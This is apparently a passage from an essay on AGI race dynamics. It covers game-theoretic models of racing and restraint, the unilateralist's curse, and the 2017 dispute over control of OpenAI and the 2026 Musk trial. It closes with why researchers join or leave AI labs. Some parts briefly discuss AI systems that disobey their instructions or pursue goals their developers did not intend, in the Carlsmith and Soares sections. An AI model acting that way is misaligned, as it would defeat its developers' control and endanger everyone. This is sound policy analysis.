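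Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10, that it works safely with probability 80%, and that the winner then takes a prize V. Otherwise, a disaster causes everyone a loss of L. Deploying first is worth 0.8V − 0.2L − 10, and letting the rival deploy is worth −0.2L. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so deploying first is better whenever V is above 12.5, however large L is. But if L is 100, deploying is better than nobody deploying only when V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as L grows.

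Fear of disaster can even make a developer hurry. If it thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, and a disaster would mean a loss of 100 points, deploying first reduces its expected loss from 30 points to 20. That is enough to justify deploying first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this 10-point difference a "saviour premium". Two rivals can each believe that their own system is safer, but at least one of them must be wrong.

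A rival removes the safety benefit of waiting only if it would deploy an equally dangerous system straight away. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable company's technology gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is intermediate, racing and mutual restraint can both be stable. If it is high, mutual restraint remains stable but unconditional racing doesn't, because a leader gains by holding back for a while even against a rival that never stops.

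Danger deters racing here because if the leader pauses, the most advanced system stays within safe limits until the follower catches up, and the follower may then slow down too. A developer who argues that somebody else would eventually build AGI therefore also has to explain why stopping wouldn't provide useful time or lead others to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a company that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, by contrast, information increases the risk. Teams in that model choose their safety level only once, so they can't use what they know to reward restraint or respond to cheating.

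### How hard companies race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, they put more into speed. Beyond a critical number, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita added that such companies may want common rules because rules would relieve the pressure to keep up. An executive can therefore sincerely call for regulation while spending billions on AGI.

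*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how rivalry pushes three AI companies to accept more risk in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common speed limit that would be best for the companies themselves, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the competition to make the companies race at that speed, so the results show how large the effect of rivalry could be but don't measure it.

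Safety requirements alone have a limited effect in this model. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to 54%, partly because the companies would put more of the rest into research. Gan similarly expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, not to slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. A company that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down less than it does.

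*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants raced by choosing repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Each unsafe move raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose unsafe moves about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to choose an unsafe move when their opponent had just made one, and players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often than players who were ahead.

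The findings about opponents and position come from analyses that the researchers hadn't planned in advance. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment didn't test whether people would be as reckless with everyone's lives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might be, and that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

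### The unilateralist's curse

The least cautious developer can decide for everyone even when nobody is trying to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. If each member relies on their own judgement, the action will be taken more often than is good for the group.

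Suppose that five developers share Ben's values and don't expect concentrated control, so each would launch AGI if the risk of extinction were below 9%. The true risk is 20%, and they estimate it at 6%, 14%, 20%, 26% and 34%. Their average is right and four of them hold back, but the one who estimated 6% launches and exposes everyone to the 20% risk. If each developer independently has a one-in-six chance of underestimating the risk enough to launch, the chance that somebody launches is 60% with five developers and 84% with ten. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

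Differences in values have the same effect as mistakes. If all five developers agreed that the risk was 20%, a sixth with Ana's values would still launch, because Ana accepts a risk of up to 33%. Such differences make it more plausible that somebody else will build AGI anyway. A cautious developer who knows that nine others could launch has good reason to expect that one of them will.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. The reference entry *Unilateralist's curse* lists three ways to follow it: talking to the others first, deciding as a group, and deferring to what the others believe or do. If the five developers pooled their estimates, they would arrive at 20% and nobody would launch. A developer can also correct for the curse on their own. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who allow for their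 own fallibility act more cautiously. For example, the developer who estimates a 6% risk should consider why the other four haven't launched.

This works for mistakes, but Ana has made no mistake, and learning that the others disagree gives her no reason to change her values. Pooling estimates also requires rivals to be honest with each other, which is difficult in a race. And if every developer had a veto, the most pessimistic one could block even a fairly safe launch. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone is usually beneficial. That is easier to accept for an invention that people can later abandon than for a launch that could kill everyone.

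### One project or several

Merging Western AGI projects would stop them racing each other, but it would also remove the rivals who could keep the merged project in check. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this trade-off. A single Western project might not race any less against China. By pooling its computing power, the United States could gain a longer lead and more time to pause later. But China might pool its own in response, and a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find a pause hard to justify to voters. A single project might also protect its models better from theft, but it might give thieves a stronger reason to try.

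The effect on power is clearer. No other Western company would have the expertise and motive to expose a hidden loyalty. A merged project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the rest of the world and would probably work more closely with the US government. It could have strict internal checks, but its leaders could remove them more easily than they could remove a competitor. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would do more harm than good.

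It also puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, and accepts that a greater danger from AI takeover could reverse the conclusion. So could different values. If merging lowers the chance of extinction by Δx and raises the chance of concentrated control by Δc, it is worthwhile when

Δx(G + L) > Δc(G + D).

Ana would accept up to 7.5 percentage points more risk of concentrated control to cut the risk of extinction by 5 points. If she expected the controller to be cruel (D = 190), she would accept only 0.75 points. The ratio (G + D)/(G + L), which measures enmity in a race, is also how many points of extinction risk a merger must remove for each point it adds to the risk of concentrated control. The people who most dread a rival's rule therefore race hardest and are the most reluctant to merge.

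Keeping several projects disperses power only if none of them gets far ahead. In May 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, whose founders had wanted a counterweight to Google and its AI lab DeepMind. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his view that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage" and an ever-growing lead. He also said the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. Russell was a paid expert for Musk's side, but if he is right about the lead, several projects could produce a reckless race and then a single winner with no rivals to restrain it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government.

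Sharing the prize would reduce both dangers. Forethought suggests that regulators could make the leader offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell competitors the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of somewhat weaker ones. Such rules would limit how far ahead anyone can get and make winning less valuable. In Tan's model, if the runner-up received half the prize, nobody would gain by deploying first. Gan finds that companies would slow to the pace a common rule would set if each published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, since nobody could gain a lead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work secret, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

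Forethought also suggests keeping the projects separate but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a significantly more capable AI. This could slow the race without putting one team in charge of the technology, but whoever ran the central body would hold a lot of power.

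## The 2017 dispute over who would control OpenAI

In September 2017 the founders of OpenAI came close to a deal that would have put Elon Musk in charge of the company they hoped would build AGI. Many of their emails and text messages are now public, along with parts of one founder's diary, mostly because Musk later sued. The episode is probably the best-documented case of people weighing AGI against one person's control. A forum user gathered the messages from court filings and OpenAI's blog posts into *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

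### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk to say he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If people were going to develop it anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

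Altman ruled out a world without AGI in his second sentence, so he only had to argue that a new project would be better than leaving AGI to Google. He didn't ask whether a second project would make Google work faster.

In June Altman described the mission as building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", because a future with distributed power seemed safest. Under his plan, a foundation would own the technology, and when it wasn't obvious how to use it for the good of the world, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself would decide. Musk replied that he agreed with everything. The plan would have concentrated power in five people whom nobody else could check, but neither man seems to have worried about that at the time.

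Musk worried about Google's DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. He thought its chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years. That April he wrote that the founders had created OpenAI to keep any one company or person from controlling AI. The published emails contain no evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule anything, and readers of the archive wondered why the founders singled him out.

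### Why OpenAI needed billions

In June 2017, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had come from Google's AI team, estimated that the smallest cluster of computers needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. He explained that researchers had recently learned to spread a single experiment across hundreds of processors, so a large cluster could now run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Before that, Google's extra machines had only let it run more experiments, which helped much less, and a university lab could keep up.

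In July he reported that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, another Google lab, had about 100,000. He expected the hardware for AGI to cost less than $10 billion in total. He thought computers might be fast enough for AGI in as little as four years, and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four years. That put the earliest AGI between 2023 and 2025.

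Nobody expected a charity to raise that much money easily. After a meeting on 13 July, Greg Brockman, the co-founder who kept the diary, reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans as another possible reason to change course. Brockman proposed a for-profit company starting in 2018, followed at some point by a government project. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step.

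OpenAI (2024) published these exchanges to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company. This is hard to dispute, since Musk accepted under questioning at the 2026 trial that he had been open to a for-profit arm, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He said this broke no promise as long as the arm served the nonprofit. In 2017 the founders fell out over who would run the for-profit.

### The terms

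Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, spoke to Brockman and Sutskever in late August and sent Musk notes on what they wanted. Their one apparently fixed condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it. They were flexible on almost everything else. Zilis thought they would accept "near full control" by Musk for two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. They also wanted some way to overrule him in extreme cases, a larger pool of shares for employees, and stakes for themselves somewhat above a tenth of his.

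This was a smaller concession than it sounds, because two or three years of control would end by 2020 and Sutskever didn't expect AGI before 2023. Temporary control would endanger the world only if AGI came early or the control lasted longer than agreed, which is why they cared so much about the guarantee. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company.

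The talks continued anyway, and a text exchange between Brockman and Zilis on 4 September describes Musk as fairly immovable on owning 50% to 60% of the equity. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had first suggested 90%. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Musk thought his equity should reflect his position as OpenAI's biggest backer. OpenAI says he also wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

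Musk does not appear to have sought permanent control in the board plan he set out on 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and the seats for ordinary shareholders would in practice belong to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but this would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 members, or probably 16 if it really ended up deciding the fate of the world. With 16 directors he would have a quarter of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they had invited was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

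A new director could join the board only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. If Musk had filled his four seats out of seven, any two of his appointees could have blocked every new director, and he could have kept his majority for as long as he liked. He may not have noticed this, as he wrote that he was very tired, and he didn't expect to fill the seats immediately. A contract with a fixed end date would have limited how long he kept control, but Altman testified that Musk refused to sign one.

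### "Honest Thoughts"

On the afternoon of 20 September, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". He wrote that he and Brockman had been about to make their final commitment, but had realised the day before that they were making a mistake.

Sutskever and Brockman badly wanted to work with Musk. They thought that doing so gave the mission its best chance, and they offered to give up their equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. They raised the question of control even though they believed that losing him would make OpenAI less likely to succeed.

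Their objection has two parts. First, they feared that Musk would keep control when AGI came close, whatever he intended at the time. He had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but he had shown in the talks that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

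The second part of their objection would hold even if they had trusted Musk completely. They argued that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", including one under Hassabis, so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose. This is close to the republican argument that people under a kind master are still unfree. Musk had apparently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they disagreed because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual.

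They then explained why they had taken so long to object. The prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. They hadn't thought hard about success because doing so had seemed "hubristic".

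This admission is some of the best evidence in the record, because they made it to their partners in private and it makes them look bad. It also shows that someone can sincerely dread an outcome and still ignore it. In the inequality, their D may have been enormous all along, but they acted as if c were close to zero because they gave little thought to a world in which OpenAI succeeded.

Sutskever and Brockman called Altman a genuine counterbalance to Musk, and said he had "stood his ground" on the control of AGI when they were ready to ignore the question. But they couldn't fully trust his judgement. They didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, since his reasons kept changing, and they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Altman would have had reason to resist Musk whether he objected to one person controlling AGI or wanted more control himself.

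Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He wrote that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he would be a fool paying for them to create a start-up. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. He told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages he found inconsistent and at times childish.

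Musk's anger is easier to understand from his side. He was the largest donor, and two people whose work he was funding had negotiated for weeks, then said at the last moment that they had been afraid to raise their main concerns. But he can't have been entirely surprised, since Zilis had told him about their condition on absolute control more than three weeks earlier.

### Money, Tesla and "better red than dead"

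OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives the company's account of the following months. In October Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to poach staff. They never accepted. He then argued that OpenAI should merge into Tesla.

On 6 November Brockman ranked the options in his diary. His first choice was a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) with an appropriate control structure. His second was a well-funded nonprofit, and his third was quitting to do their own thing. He also wrote that they preferred the nonprofit to Tesla.

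OpenAI says the founders wanted a for-profit company because a nonprofit couldn't raise enough money. But Brockman's first choice was a b-corp, ahead of a nonprofit that already had lots of funding. Perhaps he doubted that donations could keep growing, or wanted shares to attract staff. He may also have wanted shares himself.

Other diary entries from 2017 make that last possibility hard to dismiss. In a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, Brockman asks himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and writes that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". KTVU's notes record the first line as a statement that some plan would take him to a billion dollars, which would be more damaging, but Bloomberg Law also reports it as a question. In either version, Brockman was thinking about both control and money, and refusing Musk protected both.

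In the same diary, Brockman wrote that they couldn't tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would be a lie if they created a b-corp three months later. He thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. He also wrote, "the true answer is that we want him out."

By 31 January 2018 Musk had concluded that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He soon added that only Tesla could hope to be a counterweight to Google, and that even its chance was small. Brockman replied that they should expand OpenAI and try to remain a nonprofit. He also wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that they needed to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook because they weren't willing to destroy the world in a close race to build AGI.

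Brockman listed this outlook among the ways to keep the moral high ground, which he called OpenAI's "biggest tool", so he was giving advice on public relations as well as stating his own view. The charter OpenAI drafted that spring made a firmer commitment, that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if the project shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Musk thought the draft sounded fine. The commitment covers only projects that share OpenAI's values, so it leaves open what OpenAI would do if a rival it feared were ahead.

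When Musk left in February, he told the staff he would pursue AGI at Tesla. Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk seemed to want to build it very fast because he was worried that whoever else got it would do the wrong thing with it. Achiam told him this was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Brockman remembered Musk saying that he wouldn't work on safety because catching up mattered most, and that there was no point in the sheep dictating safety if the wolves didn't.

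Musk's reported remarks could mean that he thought a rival's rule would be nearly as bad as extinction, or only that he believed caution by a company in second place wouldn't make anyone safer. The second belief is a forecast about rivals, and someone who ranks extinction as by far the worst outcome could share it. Both accounts of the meeting also come from people with large stakes in the company Musk was suing.

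### The trial

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, and each side published the parts of the record that helped it. Musk's lawyers told the court that he had insisted on a call that OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI responded with fuller notes of the call, in which Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit" to something essentially philanthropic that is also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". Musk's lawyers also quoted Brockman's worry about stealing the nonprofit, but left out his note that Musk had been very supportive of their attempt to raise money.

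OpenAI's published accounts are also selective. Its 2024 timeline goes straight from Musk's "triggering event" in August to his demand for equity in September, leaving out Zilis's notes, which suggest that Brockman and Sutskever would have accepted Musk having near-full control for a few years. Its 2026 reply supplies the missing context for several diary entries but omits the entry about $1 billion.

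The case came to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Altman told the jury that he had been "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's demand for total control, and described a "hair-raising" moment when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died. By Altman's account, Musk said something to the effect that he hadn't thought about it much, but that maybe it should pass to his children. This was an offhand reply recalled nearly nine years later by an opponent, but the question was a good one because control that can pass to someone's children isn't temporary.

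Brockman testified that he and the others refused Musk absolute control at another meeting. According to TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026), he said that Musk stormed out and that he had feared Musk would hit him.

Musk, by contrast, told the jury that everyone had agreed OpenAI would be a charity, and that he had given about $38 million and lent his name on that basis. He said a small for-profit arm was acceptable, but that by 2023 the company and its investor Microsoft had "looted" the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come with no conditions, and that he objected only after starting a competitor, xAI. Under questioning, Musk agreed that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and that xAI has the same problem.

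Musk's lawyers concentrated on money. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman put his stake in OpenAI at almost $30 billion, and that Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't given most of it to the nonprofit. The lawyers also produced an August 2017 email in which the head of Musk's family office warned that Altman had given Brockman a deal worth $10 million, and that Brockman would naturally feel more loyal to Altman. Brockman accepted that Musk hadn't known about the deal, but denied hiding it. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, but he has an indirect one through Y Combinator.

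Altman's honesty also came up repeatedly. Former board members testified that they had removed him as chief executive in November 2023 because he lacked candour and resisted oversight. Sutskever, a board member at the time, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Altman returned five days after his removal, following protests by employees. In 2017 Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that the ability to leave was their greatest power, and they had disagreed. The events of 2023 suggest that Musk was partly right about the power of staff, although employees used it to bring back the man the board was trying to check.

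On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, so they never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. Musk said he would appeal and argued that the ruling set a precedent for looting charities, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, the law professor Shubha Ghosh says that such findings can very rarely be appealed, because the rule on time limits is usually clear.

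### The founders' choice in numbers

The inequality can show what the founders needed to agree on before they could agree about Musk. The numbers that follow are illustrative, because none of the founders wrote down a complete set.

Suppose that either OpenAI or Google will build AGI, and that the risk of extinction is the same either way. The chance of concentrated control is 60% if Google wins and 10% if OpenAI wins without having given anyone control in advance. Musk's money and reputation raise OpenAI's chance of winning from 10% to 30%, but if it wins on his terms, there is a chance k that he never gives up control.

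Without Musk, the overall chance of concentrated control is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 60% = 55%. With him, it is 0.3k + 0.7 × 60%, or 42% + 0.3k. His terms are therefore better if k is below about 43%.

| Founder's view | Chance Musk keeps control (k) | Chance OpenAI wins without him | Concentrated control without him | Concentrated control with him | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts Musk | 20% | 10% | 55% | 48% | Accept |
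| Distrusts Musk | 50% | 10% | 55% | 57% | Refuse |
| Distrusts Musk but sees no other money | 50% | 0% | 60% | 57% | Accept |
| Trusts Musk but expects equally good funding elsewhere | 20% | 30% | 45% | 48% | Refuse |

D doesn't appear in this table. When the risk of extinction is fixed, anyone who prefers shared success to concentrated control should choose whichever option makes concentrated control less likely, whether they would find one-person rule mildly unpleasant or worse than death. Whether the founders agreed about Musk therefore doesn't show how similar their values were.

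A founder's values start to affect the decision if Musk's money also speeds up the race. Suppose it adds 5 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The founder who trusts him thinks his terms would reduce the chance of concentrated control by 7 points. With Ana's values (G = 10, D = 10, L = 20), accepting gains 0.07 × 20 = 1.4 but loses 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so this founder now refuses. If the founder instead thought concentrated control was as bad as extinction (D = 20), the gain would be 0.07 × 30 = 2.1, and they would accept. So someone who held the "better red than dead" view would be warier of a fast, well-funded OpenAI than someone who feared Google's rule as much as extinction.

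It also matters who would be in control. A founder with Ana's values might expect Musk to share the benefits (D = −4) and any other controller to neglect people (D = 10). For that founder, going without Musk scores 0.55 × 20 = 11 points below certain shared success, while accepting his terms scores 0.3 × 6 + 0.42 × 20 = 10.2 points below it, even if he is certain to keep control for ever. It would therefore have been consistent for Musk to fear one-person rule by Hassabis and ask for control himself if he was confident that he would use it well, but the others had no way to check whether that confidence was justified.

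### Forecasts, trust, self-interest and values

The founders' forecasts are the easiest to recover because they wrote some of them down. In November 2017 Brockman noted Musk's view that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard that OpenAI needed $10 billion. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant to Google without dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%." He was right that donations wouldn't be enough but wrong about what OpenAI could do without him, since by May 2026 it was worth $852 billion. A founder who believed Musk's forecast in 2017 had a strong reason to accept his terms or move to Tesla, while one who didn't could hold out.

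There is just as much evidence of distrust. Sutskever and Brockman feared that Musk would keep control and couldn't work out what Altman wanted. Altman lost trust in the two of them, and Musk suspected all three of using his money to build a start-up. The emails don't settle who was right, and the trial didn't help much. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* judged that neither side had offered a clean or reassuring story.

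Self-interest is harder to measure, because refusing Musk served the other founders' wealth and power as well as their stated principles. The useful evidence comes from times when money and principle conflicted. By their own admission, Brockman and Sutskever didn't press the question of control in the summer of 2017 because they were content with their equity. In September they offered to give that equity up, but Musk ended the talks before they had to follow through. Money influenced them at least once, but it wasn't all they cared about. Brockman's $30 billion is weak evidence about his motives in 2017, when he was wondering how to reach $1 billion.

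Differences in values are the hardest to find. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all wrote or testified that no one person should control AGI, but none of them said how much risk of extinction they would accept to prevent that. One reader of the archive suspected that they were franker on the phone, and they may have been. Sutskever wanted to discuss his plan for securing hardware on a call, and Altman once told Musk that he would rather not put his thoughts on fundraising in an email. But they may never have compared their values, since they could argue over Musk's terms without disagreeing about how bad a dictatorship would be.

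## Why people join, stay at or leave AGI companies

People who explain why they joined or left an AGI company argue mostly about what rivals would do and what one person can achieve from inside. They rarely disagree about how bad extinction would be. Their stated reasons aren't always their real ones, but they show which considerations each person thinks can justify the decision.

### Joining despite the danger

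Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help write the document that describes the character and values Claude should have, a role he thought suited his background in philosophy. He tolerates the company's work because it has rivals, but he joined because of the difference he hoped to make in this role.

Carlsmith also gave a good argument against taking the job. Much of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, and systems that faithfully follow badly written instructions account for a tenth of it. Perfect instructions would then lower the risk by only one percentage point. He thought the work was worth trying anyway, though he wasn't sure. He expected that if he left, the most likely reason would be that he could do more good elsewhere, which is consistent with basing his decision on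 what he could contribute.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in early 2025, bases his argument more on what rival companies would do. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that many developers don't believe in the risks, and that some may be content with a 10% chance of destroying the world if they also get a 10% chance of owning the most successful business ever. He rejected the idea that every company wants to slow down but doesn't dare, and said these developers would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. He expects that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off overall.

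Karnofsky thinks that if humanity stays as reckless as it is now, the odds of things going well are about 50-50, and he would accept a substantial delay to improve them. At those odds, neither Ana nor Ben would build AGI if they could choose a world without it. Karnofsky's case for joining therefore depends on what the other developers would do, and on his belief that a leading company can do things an outsider can't, such as making safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy.

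Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, reduces the good he could do outside the company. Nobody would regard him as neutral if he worked for a nonprofit, and much of a nonprofit's value comes from its neutrality. He doesn't think everyone who cares about safety should follow him to Anthropic.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, talks more about what success is worth. His father died of a rare illness in 2006. Within the next four years, according to Big Technology (2025), a breakthrough took the disease from 50% fatal to 95% curable. Amodei switched from physics to biology after the death, and later moved to AI because he thought the problems of biology were too complex for human researchers to solve alone.

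Amodei's story about his father applies Bostrom's argument about the harm done by delay to one man. That argument supports going faster only if doing so doesn't add too much risk, and Amodei seems to agree. Fortune (2025) describes his father's death as driving both his urgency about AI and his warnings about it. But a cure from another company's AI would help a patient just as much, so the story doesn't explain why Anthropic should build the AI. For that, Amodei relies on his judgement of a company's leaders. He left OpenAI in December 2020 after long disagreements with its leaders, and he says that anyone who works for insincere leaders is "just contributing to something bad". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, accused him of thinking that only Anthropic should build AI. Amodei called this an outrageous lie and said he wanted competitors to copy Anthropic's safety practices.

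### Leaving and refusing

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023. He told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. His forecast had changed, but there is no sign that his values had. He left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. He was also 75 and felt he was no longer as good at technical work, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have.

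Hinton said he consoled himself about his life's work with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't, though he evidently didn't find this very consoling. The excuse may well be true of research he did decades ago.

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022, hoping that the company would become more responsible as it got closer to AGI. He left in April 2024 because he had stopped believing that the people in charge would behave responsibly, or that he could do much about it from inside. He told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, but he was already worried about AI when he joined, so that fear alone doesn't explain why he left when he did.

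Kokotajlo also accepted a large financial risk. At the time, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. He refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the practice and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he did not lose his. But he couldn't have known that when he refused, which makes his stated reason much more believable. He went on to found the AI Futures Project.

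Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the whole effort to build AGI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that developers can't reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intend, because they grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and that developers won't get a second try if they get it wrong. They conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

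Soares called superintelligent AI "necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient" in the title of a 2022 essay, and his G may be as high as any enthusiast's. He opposes going ahead because he thinks extinction is so likely, and almost anyone who shared his estimate would do the same. At a 95% chance of extinction, going ahead would make sense only if success would be more than 19 times as good as extinction would be bad.

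The same estimate defeats the argument from rivals, because if a careful company and a reckless one are both almost certain to kill everyone, it hardly matters which of them wins. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* answers whether to work at a frontier lab with "always 'No'", arguing that no lab is on track to solve the hard problems and that all of them bring superhuman machines closer. Karnofsky and Soares differ over whether a safety-minded company's methods would noticeably lower the risk, though they could agree entirely about how the other companies would behave.

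### The resignations of 2026

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI in March 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI had signed it hours after Anthropic refused to allow unconditional military use of its models. In a statement quoted by Oreskovic (2026), Kalinowski said AI has an important role in national security, but objected to surveillance of Americans "without judicial oversight" and to lethal weapons that can act without human authorization. The News International's *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that she later said her complaint was that OpenAI had rushed the announcement "without the guardrails defined".

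Surveillance that no judge can check is a step towards concentrated control, so D plays some part in her decision. But she described these things as lines, and no benefit, however large, justifies crossing a line. She also objected to how one company had behaved, and said nothing against AGI in general. Some headlines called her OpenAI's head of robotics, but The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) carries a correction from the company, saying she had handled hardware and operations within a robotics division that somebody else led.

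A month earlier, Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI over its plans for advertising. She warned that ChatGPT could manipulate its users (CNN, 2026). Her concern was also about power, but over individual customers rather than a state.

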